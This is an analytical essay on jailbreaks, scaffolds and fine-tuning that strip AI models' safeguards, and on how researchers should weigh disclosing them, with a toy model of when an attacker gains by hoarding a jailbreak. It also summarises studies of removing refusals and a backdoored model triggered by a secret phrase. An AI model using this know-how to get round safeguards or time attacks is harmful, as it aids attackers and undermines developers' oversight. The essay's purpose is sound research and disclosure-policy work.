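# Attack and elicitation techniques that grow more harmful as AI models improve, and how to judge their disclosure

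## Safeguards, hidden capability and information hazards

Attack techniques get past the protections that stop an AI model from helping with something dangerous, and elicitation techniques draw out abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. Academics, security firms and hobbyists publish both, and for years this did little damage, largely because the models could not have helped a criminal much anyway. But a method that once got only a poor answer from a weak model may get a competent one from its successor, and whoever published the method cannot take it back. Researchers who find such a method therefore have to decide whether to judge its risk by the models people can use now or by those that will arrive while it still works.

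### How a model comes to refuse

The first stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the developer runs a vast amount of text through a neural network and adjusts its parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next piece of text slightly better. Predicting text about chemistry or computer networks well requires something close to competence in those subjects, and pretraining does not separate harmless competence from dangerous competence.

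Refusal training follows. The developer gathers requests the model should refuse and similar-looking requests it should answer, then trains the model further until it replies appropriately to each. This phase is short compared with pretraining. The developer then adds other layers around the finished model. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen both requests and answers. Access limits restrict who may use the model and for what, and let the developer suspend an account. The word "safeguard" covers all of these.

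OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI also applies a stricter version of the model's refusals and monitors longer stretches of conversation. These extra measures matter because 8.5% of the test requests still get through, and an attacker can keep trying.

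### Why the ability survives

Refusal training rewards a model for declining certain requests, but it does not reward forgetting how to answer them. Developers seldom want the model to forget, because engineers defending a network need the same knowledge as intruders. For example, OpenAI says it trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from flagged users. The model's underlying ability is the same for every user.

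*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what models know separately from how often they refuse. The researchers first gave four models chemistry questions that test potentially dangerous knowledge but sound innocent enough to pass the safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests a weapon-maker might send and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on knowledge, 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge. These models are old now, and a question set is only a stand-in for real ability. Still, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have looked alike on refusal rates alone, though o1 was withholding far more knowledge. A model can also look safe merely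 because it is weak, in which case the test doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold on a stronger model.

A model's ability can also stay hidden because nobody has elicited it yet. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with better tools or more time. Tests with the safeguards switched off therefore also give only a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Published techniques draw out a model's hidden abilities in three main ways. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, can undo refusals because it adjusts the same parameters that produce them. Scaffolds are software around a model, such as tools, memory, planning steps and sometimes several agents working together, that lets it do more than it can alone. A scaffold may be dangerous because of the ability it adds, even if it leaves every safeguard in place. Jailbreak families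 are groups of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so blocking one does not stop the others. The harm from all three can grow as the underlying model improves.

### Open and closed weights

A developer's ability to fix a model after release depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and users only send requests. It can close an account, and it can retrain the model or tighten a classifier for all users at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy can fine-tune it and decide whether to use a classifier with it. The developer can release a safer successor, but the old copies keep working.

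*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) similarly distinguishes fixes that someone can impose centrally, such as a change to a website's code, from fixes that many separate people must adopt. Open-weight models are harder to patch than most software because the person who would have to install the patch may be the attacker, whereas people who run ordinary programs generally want security patches.

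Closed weights do not guarantee a repair either, because some weaknesses go too deep for a superficial change to remove, and a thief could copy the weights. The difference between closed and open weights is still large, but the period during which it protects anyone is getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a slightly longer estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so some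 disagreement is expected. On either estimate, an open-weight model, which cannot be recalled, reaches a given level of cyber ability about half a year after a closed model does.

### Information hazards

Most of this debate uses the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogued such harms but left open how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

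He sorted hazards first by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs; sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set others to work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent option among facts that are already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a pointer shortens the search. (Bostrom's three remaining forms, the template, signalling and evocation hazards, have less to do with AI attacks.)

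In Bostrom's terms, a working jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, the weakness it exploits is an idea hazard, and a ranking of known jailbreaks is an attention hazard. Deleting the prompt from a paper removes only the data hazard. Heavy-handed secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

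His second classification sorts hazards by effect and draws a distinction that AI research needs. An enemy hazard exists when an adversary grows stronger by learning something, and a competitiveness hazard exists when a rival does, even if the rival means no harm. AI findings can pose either problem. A finding carries a misuse hazard if it helps someone do harm with a model, and an acceleration hazard if it speeds up AI development.

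In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues attribute the danger of faster progress to competition between laboratories. If twenty laboratories are all within three months of the leader, each feels pressure to cut back on safety work to keep up, even the careful ones. Openly published research adds competitors. One of their examples is the paper on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

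Withholding an acceleration finding gives a laboratory only a temporary lead. Rival laboratories employ people of similar skill on the same problems, and sooner or later one of them makes the discovery or hires somebody who knows it, after which withholding it no longer slows anyone down. Bostrom describes this pattern in military research, where a leader may accept that its discoveries will leak and try to stay a few steps ahead. He adds that discoveries may leak faster as the gap widens, so that no country can keep much more than one generation of weapons to itself. In that case, hurrying would only bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner.

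A misuse finding is different because its harm does not depend on who found it first. A jailbreak does more damage when ten thousand people have it than when ten do, and it keeps doing damage as long as people run a vulnerable model, which for an open-weight model could be indefinitely. So secrecy can also have a lasting benefit, provided that attackers do not find the method themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe treat that condition as central. Attackers may discover a method independently or get it from one another, in which case publication adds little. It adds most for people who can apply a method but not invent it.

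Some findings carry both hazards. Scaffolds are the clearest example, because software that keeps a model on task through a long intrusion would probably also keep it on task through a long programming job, including work on the next model.

### The choices open to a researcher

Somebody who has found such a technique can do one of four things:

1. Publish in full, with the method, code and data that others need to reproduce it.
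2. Publish in part, for instance the measured effect and the general nature of the weakness, without the working technique.
3. Tell only the developers who could fix the problem, perhaps with publication to follow.
4. Withhold the finding from everyone.

The second choice has many gradations. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things a researcher can release or withhold separately. Withholding tools or code especially shuts out less skilled attackers and defenders.

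OpenAI tried one of these compromises in February 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news and reviews, and released them in stages. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw warns the software's maker before the public. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. In that field, a maker can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, and an attacker could often have found the flaw anyway, so publication tends to help defenders. They expected the security benefits of openness to be weaker in AI.

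Their reasoning is especially relevant to the third choice. Telling the developer works well if one company controls the model and knows how to fix the weakness. If many models share the weakness, so many people must be told that the disclosure is hardly private, and an open-weight developer can address it only in future models.

Wasil and colleagues point out that waiting is easier to reverse than publishing, since a researcher can release withheld findings later but cannot make published ones secret again. They propose that laboratories store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Like them, I think waiting has a drawback, because outsiders who might have found flaws or built defences lose that time.

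### What frontier models can do at the end of 2026

How much a safeguard bypass matters depends on the capabilities the safeguards restrict, and in cyber operations those capabilities changed fast during 2026. OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this standard, and in September it classed Astra as its first Critical model.

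Outside testers saw the jump too. The security company behind Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* set models to find flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top tier. (The difficulty labels plainly do not track what models find difficult.)

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a result from 1 December 2026 on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's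 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The test was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. No human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than intended. The result is therefore not a good estimate of the success rate against real companies. These conditions do less to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. AISI also regards the figures as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human operator might have improved them.

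Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models with cyber ability comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on the lag AISI has measured.

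## When the harm of a technique grows with the model it is used on

Whether a technique becomes more dangerous as models improve depends on how long it keeps working and on how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. The product of the two gives a definition:

harm at a later date = chance that the technique still works × capability gain at that date

The capability gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the technique and what the same attacker can do with tools and models that need no new technique (the free baseline). A technique grows more harmful with better models if this product rises as models improve.

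Suppose a technique has a 30% chance of still working in a year, and the gain from using it grows eightfold over that year. Its expected harm rises to 2.4 times the starting level, even though the technique will probably have stopped working. With a 5% chance, expected harm falls to 0.4 times the starting level. More generally, if the chance that the technique still works halves every h months and the gain doubles every g months, expected harm rises whenever h is greater than g.

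The formula measures only what a technique adds to one attacker's ability. The damage also depends on how many people use the technique, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A technique that still "works" may also add nothing to an attacker's ability. A jailbreak may work forever on a two-year-old model, but the gain is zero if free models have overtaken that model.

### Five techniques

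A toxin recipe keeps working, but it does not improve. The advantage it gives shrinks as free models get better at giving such instructions, and disappears once theirs are equally good. The exception is when models learn to coach a novice through laboratory work before they can supply the recipe, which makes the recipe more useful to that novice for a while. A recipe is still unsafe to publish, because most of its harm may come soon afterward.

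A bug in one product gives an attacker whatever access that product gives, whichever model the attacker uses. Better models can make the harm start sooner, but it still ends when users install the patch. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix has always revealed the flaw to anyone skilled enough to work it out from the fix, and such models let more people do that.

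The gain from a single jailbreak prompt does depend on the model it is used on, but the prompt may stop working. The developer of a closed model can block the wording, and the next model may not be vulnerable to it. The evidence on how often jailbreaks carry over to later models is mixed.

A general method for removing refusals exploits the way developers train nearly all models, so it will probably work on the next open-weight model too, which will be more capable. This looks like the clearest example of a technique whose harm grows with the model, but only the first good method adds that growing harm. Once such a method is public, anyone can use the best open-weight model without its refusals. In The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a report that first ran in The New York Times, Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice says that stripping a model's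 guardrails was very complicated a year earlier and that people can now do it from a phone. Another method with the same effect adds almost no harm, however capable models become, unless it defeats a protection that the older methods cannot.

A scaffold usually runs with any model, so it will probably still work on later ones. Its gain may grow if a stronger model makes better use of the scaffold's tools and memory, or shrink if the stronger model can do unaided what a weaker model needed the scaffold for.

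It makes a large difference whether a researcher considers today's models or next year's when a technique keeps working and its gain grows, but little difference for the recipe and the bug. Whether the gain grows depends on how fast the free baseline is rising.

### The free baseline rises too

Anyone who finds a closed model's safeguards too troublesome can use an open-weight model instead. The baseline available to everyone is therefore roughly what the best open-weight model can do without its refusals. Refusals were only a minor obstacle in the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

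AISI's estimate that these models trail by four to seven months is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it rests on fewer tests. It also says it did little to optimise the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

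The baseline also becomes cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. An attacker may do better with many runs of a weaker, cheaper model than with one run of a stronger one.

Epoch AI finds that the leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at around three months. Its estimate for cyber ability alone is six to seven months, as Barry's comparison showed. Epoch AI also reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

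Some estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on a discussion site, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, faults at the companies that host open models may have inflated the gap measured on private benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reports a similar gap between the best open and closed models. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

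Part of this disagreement arises because a lag in months and a gap in ability are different measures. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months before it, while the best closed model at that time scored 60. So an open model can be a few months behind some closed model but far behind the best one in ability, particularly just after a jump. AISI adds that its lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will reproduce the leap that closed models made in April 2026.

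### The same lag, a wider gap

A simple calculation shows how the free baseline and the capability gain can both grow. The most convenient unit of ability for it is the time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues at the research organisation METR defined this as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

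Growth has been faster since then. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and at 89 days for models since 2024. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives about 129 days for the period since 2023, using data through April 2026.

This example assumes that horizons double every four months and that free models lag the frontier by four months. The frontier starts at 16 hours, the higher of the two values that *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* considers for the strongest model then measured, so free models start at 8 hours.

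| Months from the start | Frontier | Free models | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 2 | 16 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 2 | 32 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 64 hours | 2 | 64 hours |

After a year, the free models are eight times as capable but still lag the frontier by the same number of months. A jailbreak of the frontier model now adds 64 hours to the attacker's reach, up from 8. If harm is proportional to this gap in hours, a jailbreak with more than a one-in-eight chance of still working after a year has a higher expected harm then than at the start.

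The exact figures are very uncertain. Depending on where the doubling time falls in METR's interval, a 16-hour horizon would grow to between 77 and 170 hours in a year. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so a horizon of 128 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure. The tasks are also software and research work, which is only a stand-in for crime. The pattern is more reliable than the figures. As long as both groups of models improve at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their horizons stays constant and the gap in hours widens. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a ratio of between 1.9 and 3.1.

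Which column matters depends on the harm. The ratio matters most in a contest between attackers and defenders who both use AI. If a bank's defenders have the frontier model and its attackers have free ones, the defenders have a twofold advantage, which a jailbreak removes. A jailbreak a year later removes the same twofold advantage, so by this measure the harm has not grown.

The gap matters when damage rises with how much skilled work the attacker can get done. An attacker who earns in proportion to the length of the task, for example by copying a firm's research, gets eight times as much from the jailbreak after a year.

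Other harms become possible only when models reach a certain level of capability. In the example, the frontier reaches 40 hours after a little over five months, and free models reach it four months later. If an attack would take an expert 40 hours, a jailbreak on the frontier model makes it possible only during those four months, because no model can do it before then and free models can do it afterwards. This window is as long as the lag between frontier and free models, however fast models improve, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Faster progress opens such windows for harder and presumably worse attacks, and a single window is enough for an attack with permanent consequences to do lasting harm.

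Deciding how serious a given gain is takes a severity scale, and the scales in use differ in the baseline they assume.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

If a jailbreak will be worth more on next year's model, an attacker who has it has a reason not to use it yet. The 2026 blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* contains a toy model of that choice. In the post, "jailbreak" means any technique for extracting harmful work, including scaffolds that split a harmful task among several agents.

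The attacker chooses a wait of Δ months. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). It may die because the developer improves its classifiers, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it fails on newer models. Model capability doubles every τ months, and the author assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value: a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The value after the wait is therefore 1 + Δ/τ, and the expected value is

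U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Each further month adds 1/τ to the value and cuts the chance of survival by a proportion of about ln 2/h. At the best moment the two effects cancel, so that 1/τ = (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ). Solving for Δ, and ruling out negative waits, gives

best wait = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

With this kind of decay, the jailbreak's average lifetime is h/ln 2. The rule is to wait for this average lifetime minus the time capability takes to double, and to use the jailbreak at once if the result is negative.

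With τ set at 4.3 months, a figure taken from METR, a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months has an average lifetime of 17.3 months, and waiting 13 months maximizes its expected value. By then it has a 47% chance of still working and, if it does, is worth four times as much, so its expected value is 1.9 times its value today. With a half-life of two months, the average lifetime is only 2.9 months and waiting only lowers the expected value. Waiting raises the expected value only when the half-life is longer than about three months.

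These results depend heavily on the assumption that value grows by equal steps. The author admits it could be wrong in either direction, since value may level off in some fields and accelerate in others. If value instead doubles along with capability, as the time horizon does, the expected value becomes 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). This falls from the start if h is shorter than τ. If h is longer, it rises forever and there is no best date. For example, a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life is worth 3.8 times as much after 13 months, and its value keeps rising. Real attackers would not wait forever, because progress may slow, gangs break up, and most criminals want the money soon.

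Neither version subtracts the free baseline. Doing so changes the answer when value grows by equal steps, because free models gain a unit every τ months just as the frontier does, so with a constant lag the jailbreak's advantage over them never grows. An attacker who could use free models anyway then gains nothing by waiting and is better off using the jailbreak immediately. When value doubles with capability, the advantage doubles too, and waiting is exactly as worthwhile as it was before the subtraction. So such an attacker has a reason to hoard the jailbreak only if the gap in harm between frontier and free models widens, and growth in the frontier model's ability is not enough to ensure that.

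Attackers also have reason to wait if a model is useful to them only above some capability threshold. The author suspects that many competent groups avoid jailbreaking because models are still too weak for their purposes. Such a group would do best to hold a jailbreak until the frontier model can do the job, then use it before free models can do it too.

Political scientists studied this kind of decision before anyone applied it to AI. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a state or criminal with a secret way into a target's computers. This access has two properties: persistence, the chance that it survives a year unused, and stealth, the chance that it survives a year in which its owner uses it. The owner knows what is at stake now but only the odds for later years, and chooses how high the stakes must be before using the access.

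In one example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is 10%, the owner should act whatever the roll. If persistence is 100%, the owner should wait for a four or higher. Low stealth, high persistence and rare but very high stakes all favour waiting.

The jailbreak model leaves out stealth. Its author notes that using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, but the equations don't include this effect. An attacker who can use a jailbreak without being noticed can use it both now and later, rather than having to choose.

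Axelrod and Iliev also concluded that criminals who live off stolen card details should act immediately and for as long as possible, because their stakes are constant. That conclusion would change if the target were a steadily improving AI model, since the same break-in would yield more each year. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin prefer a different model, partly because some of the quantities in Axelrod and Iliev's are hard to measure. The same problem applies to h, for which nobody has published a measured value.

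### Evidence that anyone hoards jailbreaks

There is little evidence that people save jailbreaks for stronger models. The toy model's write-up calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, but gives no example. The only reported claim is one unsourced sentence in The Spokesman-Review, which says that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that they can use it before AI companies close the loophole. That is different from saving a jailbreak for a stronger model.

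An attacker who successfully hoarded a jailbreak would leave no trace, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence against hoarding. The toy model is also weak evidence that hoarding happens, because it shows only that waiting would be rational for an attacker whose jailbreak lasts long enough.

Some jailbreaks do last. According to the same newspaper report, a way past Claude's guardrails still worked weeks after the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about it, though closing it might also have hampered people testing their own networks. The toy model's author observes that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, although the safeguards of the large American developers seem to be improving. If a widely known jailbreak can survive into a new model, a secret one probably can too. Waiting becomes worthwhile at a half-life of three months, which is not hard to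 reach.

### The comparison with software flaws

Governments and brokers stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws with no public fix. To measure how long zero-days last, Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group they call BUSBY. They treated an exploit's lifetime as over when its flaw became public. They estimated lifetimes for the 127 exploits with usable dates using survival analysis, a statistical method that allows for exploits whose flaws were still not public when the study ended.

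The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years and a median of 5.07. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. None of the characteristics tested, such as the platform or the type of flaw, reliably predicted which exploits would last.

If jailbreaks lasted that long, the toy model would recommend waiting about six and a half years. But the RAND figures are uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic, and points out that it records how often flaws become public, whereas critics of stockpiling mainly worry that an adversary will find them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, an exploit seller at the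 firm Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Of the nine exploits in the RAND data that relied on flaws bought from outsiders, those that died lasted less than a year and a half on average. An average life of one year would reduce the recommended wait to about eight months.

These data all predate AI that can search for flaws on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in cyber disclosures after the release of Claude Mythos as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. If so, stockpiled software flaws probably become publicly known sooner now than they did before 2016.

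Jailbreaks probably stop working sooner than software exploits, because the developer of a closed model receives every request and can respond the same day, whereas a software maker rarely sees what attackers do on other people's computers. Developers also replace their models every few months, and retraining may remove a weakness they didn't know about. Similarly, about 10% of the exploits in the RAND data stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, without noticing the flaw. Someone hoarding jailbreaks would have to test them on each new model, and every test shows the jailbreak to the developer.

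A sensible hoarder would therefore keep several. In another study, RAND estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. The range is wide because the life spans of the flaws and the complexity of the weapons are both uncertain. Jailbreaks may be much cheaper to find, but they also need replacing, which favours groups with money and staff.

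The arguments over stockpiled flaws also apply to a researcher who has found a jailbreak. Ablon and Bogart explain that low rates of rediscovery can support keeping a flaw secret, either because flaws are so plentiful that fixing one barely protects anybody, since an attacker will use another, or because they are so scarce that nobody else is likely to find a particular one. But when the consequences are severe, any chance that an adversary finds the flaw may be too high, and then the holder should disclose it to the maker at once.

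A researcher has less reason than a government to hoard a jailbreak, since a researcher has no operation to use it in. If some people do hoard jailbreaks, reporting one to the model's developer is more valuable than current misuse suggests, because the developer may then block a jailbreak that someone else is saving for a stronger model.

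## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Organisations routinely fine-tune models. A law firm might train an open-weight model on its past contracts so that it drafts new ones in the same style, and developers release such models partly for this purpose. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and a developer cannot easily prevent this without hampering ordinary customisation.

### Why a little training is enough

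Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and coding in place, so further training on examples of compliance only has to undo the habit of refusing.

Jain and others (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" on top of abilities that stay as they were, so a little more training brings a hidden ability back. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to make a model safe, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely reversed the effect with ten to a hundred.

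Training a model to stop refusing some kinds of requests also seems to make it stop refusing others. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) left copyright violations out of their training examples in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, but their model still answered most requests of that kind.

Fine-tuning can even remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests by accident. Qi's group fine-tuned two models on a popular set of harmless instructions, as an ordinary customer might. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model from Meta.

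Unlike many jailbreak prompts, this kind of fine-tuning does not depend on the quirks of one model. It needs only the weights of a model that learned to refuse after it acquired its knowledge, and nearly every open-weight model was trained in that order. Researchers have used the same broad approach on Llama 2, Mixtral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it worked each time.

### The first measurements

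The papers by Qi's and Lermen's groups both appeared in October 2023. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the companies' usage policies, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%.

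Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, using a single graphics processor and less than $200 in total. The largest was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had given it extensive safety training. Before fine-tuning, it refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and afterwards it refused 5 (0.6%). Its score rose from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning.

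One set of figures gives refusal rates and the other counts fully harmful answers. A model that stops refusing may still give useless answers, so a refusal rate near zero can overstate the harm. The count of fully harmful answers comes closer to measuring what an attacker gets, but neither group checked whether the answers would have worked in practice.

Lermen and colleagues did not release the fine-tuned weights, the dataset or the exact method. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before publishing and withheld their harmful requests and the raw answers, though they planned to release their code without the data needed to jailbreak a model. Withholding these materials may not have achieved much. Lermen and colleagues mention a third group that had already reported similar results on smaller models, so several teams found the weakness within a short time, and the underlying technique was already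 widely taught in machine-learning courses.

They also wrote that the risk from models of that time was limited, and that future models would probably be much more dangerous. Llama 2 with its refusals removed could write nasty letters and misleading articles. Removing refusals from a model that can run a network intrusion could do much more harm.

### Fine-tuning sold as a service

Qi's group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights, through a service that OpenAI sells. The customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The provider can therefore screen the examples, add its own safety examples, test the finished model and switch it off.

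Qi and colleagues tried several of these measures. Adding a hundred safety examples to a hundred harmful ones cut the rate of fully harmful answers from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%. OpenAI's screening had let all hundred harmful examples through, but GPT-4 flagged every one when asked to judge them, so better screening was possible. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The group trained a model to behave well unless a request contained a secret trigger, and it gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but 63.3% of those with the trigger.

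OpenAI's checks had become stricter by 2024. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several OpenAI models on data containing a small share of harmful examples. OpenAI's system detected harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had no check on the finished model, learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour.

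The checks soon failed. In February 2025, FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and an open-weight model from DeepSeek. It reports that before fine-tuning, all four refused almost every harmful request and scored at most 6% on a scale of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80%.

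Still, Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on answers would have protected the three closed models against this attack. A provider can also decline to offer its best model for fine-tuning. At the time, Anthropic allowed fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku but not of its more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Murphy and colleagues add that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks on fine-tuning services. Even so, attackers who use a service depend on the provider remaining negligent, a limit that doesn't apply to those who have the weights.

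### Whether the ability survives

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can also damage its abilities, which limits how dangerous it is. One of the FAR.AI team's fine-tuned DeepSeek models scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality of its answers had dropped sharply. Although this model would have looked more dangerous on benchmark score alone, they chose a different version for their main result after checking by hand that its answers were usually detailed.

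The team also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, rather than the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The result shows that a reasoning model of moderate size loses its refusals as readily as others do, but the team did not test the full R1.

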